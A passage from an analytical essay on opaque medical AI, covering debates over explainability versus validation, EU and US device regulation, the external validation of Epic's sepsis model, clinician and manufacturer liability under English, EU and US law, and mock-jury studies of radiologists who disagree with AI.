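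*The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophy paper, calls this position reliabilism and traces it to a demand that machine learning models meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. On this view, the radiologist reading the former smoker's scan would need to know how often such scores had been right for patients like him, on scanners like hers, but not what raised his score.

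### London's argument from medical practice

The philosopher London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes the kind of explanation that people traditionally expected from expert systems. A system, or the expert relying on it, had to show how its advice followed from known causes in the field and from principles for acting on them. His case against requiring this of medical AI runs roughly as follows:

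1. The requirement makes sense only where experts have reliable knowledge of causes.
2. Medicine often lacks that knowledge. Doctors know that many treatments work without knowing why, and their theories are often incomplete or wrong.
3. Relying on a plausible theory without testing it can harm patients.
4. Careful testing can show that something works even if nobody can explain it.
5. Preferring an explainable tool to a more accurate opaque one therefore costs patients accuracy and gives them little that is reliable in return.

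The third premise has good historical support. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict death. When a large trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker because software may perform differently with a new scanner or another hospital's way of keeping records, while an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. One good trial therefore proves less about software than about a drug, though this doesn't show that software needs explanations.

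London's answer to the pneumonia case is also to restrict a tool to the task for which it has proved accurate. The networks predicted quite accurately who would die under the care that hospitals were then giving. Using them to decide who could go without that care would have been a mistake, because nobody had tested them for that. The rule is sound, but the pneumonia researchers recognised the danger only because they had seen the asthma pattern in a readable model.

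### Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam on explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, but they start from the faults of existing explanations. They argue that doctors and patients want an explanation to tell them whether to trust a particular output, and that current methods cannot do this. A radiologist shown a heat map, for example, tends to assume that the software responded to whatever she would have noticed herself.

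They add that an explanation comes from a further calculation, which may be wrong and which makers seldom test. An explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing. They conclude that thorough validation in many different groups of patients is a more direct way to achieve the safety that people hope explanations will provide, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. They would still let developers and auditors use explanations to look for faults across many cases.

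Their argument depends on the state of the technology, which could improve. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes current explanation methods as unstable, often unfaithful to the model and poorly validated in clinical use. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand a tool, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Validation also doesn't fully meet the original need, because an error rate does not show which outputs are wrong.

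### Rudin's reply

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that developers usually do not have to choose between accuracy and readability. Like Ghassemi and colleagues, she distrusts explanations added to an opaque model. She points out that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. But she concludes that developers should build readable models from the start. She argues that these usually perform about as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful named items.

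Rudin also proposes a legal rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

For risk scores, the evidence largely supports her view. The readable pneumonia model recovered most of the neural networks' advantage. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction, and found no average difference in performance in the comparisons with a low risk of bias.

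Readable models are harder to build for images. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, (2024) built AsymMirai, a more readable version of Mirai, a network that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. AsymMirai bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breasts and shows where they are. Its AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, compared with 0.71. AsymMirai also keeps Mirai's early layers, so a radiologist can see where the breasts differ but not how the network turned the image into the quantities it compares. This is useful progress, but AsymMirai is neither fully readable nor as accurate as Mirai.

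Rudin's reply is weakest for language models, which take in free text of any kind and use billions of weights to answer. No short formula can do this. Developers can sometimes narrow the task. For instance, a language model could extract smoking history and nodule size from a doctor's notes, and software could enter them into a published formula. A doctor could check both steps, but such a system would not replace an assistant that answers open questions.

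### Evidence for approval in Europe and the United States

Device law already follows much of the tested-performance view. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the product before it can carry the CE mark. The regulation does not require the maker to explain each output.

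EU guidance divides the clinical evidence for software into three parts. For the lung software, the maker would have to show that the features it measures are associated with cancer, that it measures them correctly and reliably, and that its results are clinically useful for the intended patients. The maker must also keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale and report serious incidents. But the maker proposes how much evidence is enough and can often use stored scans instead of a new trial. The notified body can disagree, but the public usually can't see what persuaded it. The Commission's proposed revision of device law would change some of these rules.

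Most AI devices in the United States take the 510(k) route, where the rigor of the review depends partly on the older product chosen for comparison. A new device passes more easily if that product is weak.

A maker may change its software after approval, but a significant change normally needs a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA agrees, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of the lung software might retrain it for a new scanner, provided its sensitivity stayed above an agreed level. The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

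Monitoring after release is less developed. US makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that they learn about. This works better for a broken pump than for a mistakenly low malignancy score, because people may not connect a missed cancer with the software. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use (Malek, *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*). Healthcare Dive reported that the industry group AdvaMed opposed new universal duties and preferred to build on existing quality rules. The American Hospital Association asked for risk-based measurement standards for vendors and developers.

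### The test of Epic's sepsis model

A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of US hospitals shows why a maker's own figures may not be enough. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, built the model, which calculated a sepsis risk score throughout a patient's stay. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but it had not put the model through FDA review, and few outsiders had tested it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, much closer to guessing than Epic's figures suggested.

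The researchers then set the alarm at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. It would have gone off in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. Clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients for each case of sepsis found, and the alarm would have missed 1,709 cases, or 67%. An alarm could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, but it identified only 183 of them.

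One possible cause of the gap is that Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes and by when clinicians intervened, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A model trained to predict treatment may learn to detect that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Later work at Michigan supports this explanation. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found an AUC of 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and around 0.5 with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

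In response to the 2021 study, Epic said that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. Tuning can mean choosing a better alarm threshold, but this would not raise the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Retraining on local data might raise it.

The model was also a form of logistic regression, a kind of formula doctors can read, but hospitals could not examine it fully because Epic kept the details secret. Disclosure might have revealed the flawed definition of sepsis earlier, but only a test on patients could show how much that definition reduced the model's accuracy.

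*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan switched the model off in April 2020 because changes in its patients during the COVID-19 pandemic had caused too many false alarms. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' antibiotic orders and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use.

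A poor AUC does not prove that a tool is useless, however. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of the original score in one emergency department, where alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the other group. The benefit presumably depended on how staff responded to the alerts as well as on the score, so patients at a hospital without such pharmacists might not benefit.

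### Failures that an average can hide

A tool can pass a test on average and still fail one group of patients badly. Suppose that a maker tests the lung software on 1,000 cancers, 100 of them in scarred lungs:

| Lungs | Cancers | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scarred | 900 | 846 | 94% |
| Scarred | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A doctor who saw only the headline figure of 90% would not know that the software misses nearly half of the cancers in scarred lungs. Supporters of testing can reply that regulators should demand separate figures for each important group, but this requires much larger studies. If the test included only 100 cancers, about ten would be in scarred lungs. If the software flagged five of those ten, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%.

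Validation also depends on someone thinking of the right patient groups to test. Few people would have thought to test the pneumonia models on asthmatic patients treated without intensive care. Readable models and explanations can support validation by suggesting what to test.

### Testing the tool together with its user

When a doctor makes the final decision, the accuracy of that decision can differ from the accuracy of the tool alone, because clinicians sometimes reject good advice or accept bad advice. A regulator who saw only the tool's accuracy would not know how often they did either.

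The FDA sometimes asks for studies of tool and user together. For several kinds of software that help radiologists find or classify lesions, its rules require makers to show that the software improves radiologists' performance. Makers usually do this with a reader study, in which a group of doctors interprets the same images with and without the software. The rules for software that only moves urgent scans up the queue do not require the same proof. In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and UK regulators also jointly published non-binding principles, advising developers to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team".

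The EU's device rules contain no general requirement to compare clinicians with and without the software, though a notified body may ask for such a study.

Even a good reader study may miss automation bias if it reports only an overall result, or if it ends before doctors have grown used to the software. Regulators could ask for doctors' accuracy to be reported separately for the cases the tool gets wrong, though the study would need enough of these cases for the figure to be reliable.

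### The FDA's paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to test because users can enter almost anything and the same question may get different answers. In August 2026, the FDA discussed how to regulate it in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not policy, and the agency states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, does not set out what evidence makers should submit, and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

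The paper sketches a two-axis risk scheme based on how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists the scheme's four levels of independence as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with professional supervision, and fully autonomous. A score for future heart disease is non-directive, for example, while advice to go to an emergency department directs action. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may move along the independence axis within one conversation, from general information to increasingly specific direction.

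The FDA is considering a competency-based approach to evaluating products before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the approach takes into account that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing. Makers would first test the finished product, not just the underlying language model, on benchmarks of medical knowledge, analysis, safety and communication. They would then confirm the results clinically, perhaps through tests on past patients' data, a study with clinicians, or "shadow deployment", in which the product runs alongside real care without influencing it. Shadow deployment is safe for patients but cannot reveal automation bias, because no clinician acts on the output.

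The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of outputs, and watch for declining performance. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. Some caution is reasonable, since patients bear the risk until monitoring finds a problem. Epic's model, for example, was already in hundreds of hospitals when the Michigan team published its results.

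Another problem is that many products rely on another company's language model, which that company may update. The FDA suggests that developers of such models could voluntarily give it confidential information in a master file, which device makers could refer to in their applications.

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. The business group warns that if small differences in classification bring much heavier duties, companies will design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency", which is sensible because a chatbot that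 passes a broad medical examination may still fail to recognise when a patient needs urgent care.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate them. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so an approval modelled on a medical licence could blur that division of authority.

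Covington expects that formal policy may take months or years, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. A lawyer told the publication that most companies with generative tools were keeping to uses that do not trigger device rules. The FDA has therefore not tested or approved the performance of the language-model assistants that many doctors already consult.

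## The case for moving liability from clinicians to makers and hospitals

Even a tool that has passed every test will make mistakes in use. When one of those mistakes injures a patient, the clinician or her employer now usually bears the cost. Liability reformers would shift more of it to the companies that design opaque tools and to the hospitals that buy them or require staff to use them.

Their main argument is that makers and hospitals can do most to prevent errors. Suppose the lung software misses nearly half of the cancers in scarred lungs. The maker can discover this by testing more scans of scarred lungs and correct it for every customer by retraining the network. A hospital can compare products before it buys one, check results against later diagnoses and switch off a tool that performs badly. A radiologist may meet the fault only a few times a year and never recognise the pattern.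 If she is liable for the missed cancers, the company that could fix the fault has less financial reason to do so.

The same could be true of a faulty infusion pump. Opacity strengthens the argument because a radiologist who sees only a score has little chance of noticing a fault in the software.

### The clinician as a "liability sink"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, fear that clinicians will absorb legal blame for errors they had little power to prevent, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Their example is software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept the recommendation or override it, but she may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. NHS guidance in England nevertheless requires a health professional to make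 the final decision, and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

Lawton and colleagues compare a clinician's position with that of a driver in a partly self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, yet under a fault-based system such as the UK's, the driver would probably be liable. The comparison fits a doctor responding to an urgent alert better than a radiologist reading a screening scan, who has time to look again.

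Claimants also have practical reasons to sue the clinician. To sue the maker, they must find and prove a defect in a complicated product, which requires expensive experts. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and under vicarious liability the clinician's employer, who can pay, answers for the clinician's negligence at work. The claimant could also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training.

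England's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, makes suing the maker even less attractive. According to Lawton and colleagues, software supplied without hardware appears to fall outside the Act. Courts applying the Act also assess a product as it was when supplied, so later updates do not count. The Act gives makers a defence based on the state of scientific knowledge at that time. A clinician who loses a case can seek a contribution from the maker, but then faces the same problems of proof, and the maker may have excluded such claims by contract.

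Hospitals already bear much of the financial cost of these errors because, as employers, they usually pay the damages. Reform in England would therefore change makers' incentives more than hospitals'. Clinicians mainly bear the finding of fault and the distress that goes with it. Lawton and colleagues would reduce this burden partly by changing the tools. Instead of recommending insulin, for example, the software could predict the results of each treatment and leave the doctor and patient to choose. The doctor would still be liable, but for a decision she had made herself.

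### Negligence under Bolam and Bolitho

In English law, a wrong diagnosis alone does not make a doctor negligent. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two cases that set the test. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had used neither relaxant drugs nor physical restraint. The hospital won because medical practice on these precautions varied, and a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

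In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that expert opinion defending a clinician's decision must have a logical basis. A child had died after a failure to intubate him, and the court accepted the expert opinion for the defence. But *Bolitho* allows a judge to reject a common practice if, for example, new research or better technology has made it indefensible.

The claimant must show that a breach of duty and a resulting injury are both more likely than not. Guidelines often carry great weight, especially those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and devices for the NHS. A doctor who follows them has good evidence that she acted reasonably, while one who departs from them needs to explain why.

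Suppose the radiologist overrules the software's high score, reports an old scar and does nothing further, and the spot turns out to be cancer. Under *Bolam*, she would need evidence that responsible radiologists would also have done this. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could ask whether their view was logical when a repeat scan in three months would have cost little and a missed cancer could be fatal. English courts have found it indefensible not to refer a patient for tests where serious harm was unlikely but possible. The score might therefore give her a reason to investigate further, even if she had no duty to believe it.

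### Berz on statistically superior AI

Berz concludes that negligence law does not require a doctor to defer to a machine solely because it outperforms the average doctor.

One of Berz's reasons is that doctors vary in accuracy. If the software finds 90% of cancers and the average radiologist finds 80%, a specialist who finds 95% has little reason to defer to it. Patients vary too, and a tool that helps most of them may harm a group that its training data left out. Berz also argues that doctors cannot sensibly weigh a risk that nobody has given them the means to estimate, and that a CE mark offers less assurance about that risk than drug approval does.

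She supports the argument with cases in which English courts hesitated to infer the cause of one person's illness from statistics about a population. This comparison is less convincing, because those courts had to decide what had caused a past injury, while doctors have to decide what to do before they know the answer, and probabilities are often the best guide they have. In the earlier example, the software was right in 69% of its disagreements with the radiologist, which is a reason for the radiologist to defer to it unless she has other evidence, such as an old scan showing the same spot.

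Berz proposes two stages of transparency instead of a statistical test. Pre-deployment transparency covers what users can learn before a hospital adopts the tool, including its intended scope, the source of its data and its known limits. Post-deployment interpretability means that the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why the tool produced each output, though she need not understand the whole algorithm. The lung software might show her the size and growth rate that raised the score, how uncertain the score is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

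A doctor has a duty to follow the tool only if its use is also lawful and suitable for the patient, and a body such as NICE has endorsed it. Even then, she may depart from its advice if she can give a clinical reason. If these conditions are not met, she may decide for herself whether to follow the advice, provided she does so reasonably.

The second stage is the weak point because Berz relies partly on heat maps and similar methods, which Ghassemi and colleagues and Rudin consider unreliable. If no method can faithfully explain an image network's score, her test would never create a duty to follow that network, however accurate it became. If courts accepted unfaithful explanations, a doctor could have a duty to follow advice she had only seemed to understand. Some of the information Berz wants avoids this problem, since a maker doesn't need to explain the network to test whether a warning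 about unusual patients works.

### Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau on a duty to use better tools

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue instead that existing malpractice law will require doctors to use machines in some fields once the machines are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. They fear that hospitals might then leave diagnosis entirely to machines, and that doctors might lose the ability to check them. They would therefore change the standard of care to keep doctors meaningfully involved.

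Froomkin and colleagues mainly consider whether a doctor must use a tool, while Berz also considers whether the doctor must follow a particular output. Berz accepts that a tool in general use can become part of ordinary competent practice. For Froomkin and colleagues, superior performance is enough to create a duty, but Berz also requires endorsement and transparency.

If the hospital had not bought the lung software and the radiologist missed a patient's cancer, Froomkin and colleagues' argument would help the patient's claim, provided he could prove that the software was better. Berz would first ask whether NICE had endorsed the software and whether users could have learned its limits. If the hospital had the software and the radiologist overruled an unexplained score, Berz would not find her negligent for that alone. Froomkin and colleagues' argument does not settle this second case, but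 a court that required her to use a superior tool would probably expect her to have a good reason for rejecting its answer.

Suppose the software gave a cancer a low score and the doctor relied on it. Berz considers it reasonable, at first sight, to rely on an endorsed tool. The doctor would be less protected if the instructions warned about scarred lungs, or if an earlier scan showed that the spot had grown. Berz thinks a doctor may have a duty to investigate further when the consequences are grave and the tool gives no discernible reason for its output.

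### Missing records and adverse inferences

A claimant may be unable to prove any of this if nobody kept the software's output. Berz argues that English law already gives courts a partial remedy called an adverse inference, in which a judge draws a conclusion against the party responsible for the missing evidence.

In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise assessments, so the court treated the claimant's evidence more favourably and viewed the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, the court did not draw the inference the claimant wanted from the absence of a call log, because the defendant had no duty to keep one. Neither case formally reversed the burden of proof.

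If a hospital had a duty to record the former smoker's score but deleted it, a judge could more readily accept the patient's account of what the radiologist had seen. Berz, who writes that whoever uses the black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it," would apply the same rule to records of how the doctor interpreted the output.

This helps less when the hospital has kept all its records but the network is impossible to interpret, since nobody has lost or withheld an explanation. Retention periods also matter, and the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is short for cancer because a patient may not learn of a missed tumour until years after the scan.

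### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue the maker. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a machine, downloaded or used as an online service. Makers also remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

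A patient must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps him in two ways.

First, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also do so if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

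The second presumption covers cases that are technically difficult to prove. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that it exists. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning and innovative medical devices as possible sources of such difficulty. Under the preamble, a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

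Disclosure could produce test results showing how much worse the lung software performed on scarred lungs. If the maker had not warned hospitals of this, the patient would have a strong argument that the product was defective. The missed cancer alone would be much weaker evidence of a defect, because even excellent software misses some cancers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have yet to decide whether to compare AI with a competent doctor, with other software or with both.

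The patient's claim against the maker would fail if the radiologist would have dismissed the spot whatever its score, because the defect would not have caused the harm. But if the defect and the radiologist's negligence both contributed, the directive does not let the maker use that negligence to reduce what it owes the patient. The maker could seek a contribution from the radiologist or the hospital under national law. This moves some of the cost and the risk of litigation to the maker, while a careless doctor can still be liable.

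Hospitals face less liability under the directive unless they alter a product. An organisation that substantially modifies software outside the maker's control and then puts it into service can become liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a tool on its own patients' data might therefore take on a manufacturer's liability, even if the retraining made the tool more accurate.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The directive does not change the law in England, where the 1987 Act still applies.

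The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume some of the links between a defendant's fault and the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal may matter little for clinical decision support because, as Berz points out, the proposal treated cases in which a person acts on an AI system's advice as raising no special difficulty. She disagrees, because a doctor may not be able to detect a false pattern behind the advice.

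### The Alabama heart-screening case

American courts have decided few comparable cases. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that the head of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, had seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. He said in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026) that the legal system has established ways to sue doctors and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable.

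Commentators cite a case about a heart-screening program. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the program's developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* is more complicated than this account suggests.

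Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests in 2015 after his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic's staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each as normal or abnormal using protocols developed by a doctor at the University of Minnesota. The report described the ultrasound of his left ventricle as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he had a clean bill of health. He died about two weeks later from an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

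His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise for several reasons. The licence made the doctors responsible for interpreting results and diagnosing patients. She had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, and she had no evidence of either. Her own heart specialist said that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put her husband through it. The court did accept, however, that a serious mistake in the software's report could foreseeably injure a patient.

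The court also revived two sets of claims that the lower court had dismissed. The fraud claim against HeartWise could proceed because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's statements about the program, which its brochure described as "comprehensive". The negligence claims against the clinic and doctors could proceed because nobody had properly put them before the lower court. The ruling did not find anyone liable.

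The case gives makers some protection if their contracts leave diagnosis to doctors, but not general immunity. Someone suing with evidence that the lung software had a faulty threshold, for example, would have a stronger claim than Sampson's widow. The case also has little bearing on opacity, since the dispute was over the program's limits and how HeartWise had advertised it.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

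In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association wants makers and vendors to be responsible. It also wants any hospital, insurer or other organisation that requires doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for the resulting harm. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

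The case for moving liability away from clinicians is strongest where the doctor had no real chance to prevent the error. For instance, triage software might underestimate how ill a patient is before the doctor knows the patient has arrived. A tool might also give plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot verify. The case is less clear for the lung scan, because the radiologist can read the image herself.

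Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should be responsible for monitoring performance, and say that flaws are hard to find because many tools are "black boxes". This supports the part of the proposal aimed at makers, but the association would also make hospitals pay for errors in tools they impose on staff. The device makers' group AdvaMed opposes universal monitoring duties and wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices. These positions concern regulation and do not directly address the proposal on liability. If makers faced more lawsuits, however, they would have their own reasons to monitor their products.

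Doctors disagree about how far responsibility should move. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

### Mock juries and the radiologist who disagrees

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have tested how American jurors might judge a radiologist who misses something that AI detects. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their first experiment, which had more than 1,300 participants from the general public. They considered invented lawsuits over a missed brain bleed and a missed lung abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, with these results for the brain bleed:

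| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and they knew how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI detected the bleed | 73% |
| AI detected it, and they knew its error rate | Less than 73% |

The share who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist missed a bleed that AI had detected than when she missed it without AI. When AI had also missed the bleed, the share was only six points lower than without AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the lung case, 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had detected the cancer, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

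Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and expect it to be right. Error rates correct this impression and help jurors judge whether the radiologist acted reasonably. In the earlier screening example, about two in three flagged spots were harmless, so a radiologist who overruled flags at random would usually be right. Jurors see only a case in which she was wrong, so without the error rate they may not realise how often the software raises false alarms.

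In a second experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the team varied how the radiologist worked. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who reported no brain bleed although AI had correctly flagged one. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result visible, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

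The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, which used the same hypothetical case, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Double reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreement, though the two figures come from separate groups of participants. The experiment does not show whether double reading would also help when AI misses the bleed. It also does not show that a second reading finds more bleeds, since the radiologist in the hypothetical case was wrong both times. Hospitals may still find the result useful. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and one of the researchers, told Radiology Business, in *Medical malpractice and AI*, that it could inform decisions about buying AI, setting workflows and settling cases.

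### Whether liability creates pressure to defer

These experiments suggest that American radiologists have a legal reason to act on AI findings they doubt. If a radiologist orders a needless follow-up scan, the patient may be anxious for three months but will probably not sue. If she dismisses a real cancer that the software flagged, a jury may judge her more harshly than if she had never used the software. Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so the patient's lawyer could show the jury the finding she dismissed. Bernstein expects some doctors to practice defensive medicine, ordering extra scans and examinations that add to costs and anxiety.

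The legal pressure to defer to the software is less clear when it finds nothing. In the first experiment, a negative result gave the radiologist little protection unless jurors also learned how often such results were wrong. She therefore has a stronger legal motive to follow alerts than to rely on negative results, which would encourage more testing rather than deference in every case.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller and more general effect in treatment decisions. The study surveyed 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Everyone read about a cancer patient who was harmed after receiving either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy.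 The doctor had either accepted or rejected the hospital AI system's recommendation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

The average ratings are easiest to compare by the dose that the patient actually received:

| Participants and dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
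|---|---|---|
| US adults, standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians, nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every row, participants judged the doctor more favorably when the AI had recommended the dose she gave. Among US adults, the difference was 0.42 points for both standard and nonstandard doses. The largest difference, 0.76 points, was among German physicians judging a nonstandard dose. The differences were too small to rule out chance for German physicians judging a standard dose and German adults judging a nonstandard dose.

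The US results match an earlier study of 2,000 adults, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Both studies cast doubt on a common fear that malpractice law discourages doctors from following unusual AI advice. Participants judged accepting and rejecting a nonstandard recommendation about equally reasonable. But when the AI recommended standard care, they judged rejecting it clearly worse than accepting it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow such advice.

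These studies don't measure what happens in court, because participants read short accounts and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case. In Tacconelli and colleagues' study, average ratings stayed above the midpoint even for doctors who had rejected the AI's advice. The findings also apply poorly to England, where a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury. However, the German physicians' answers suggest that professional expertise may not remove the effect.

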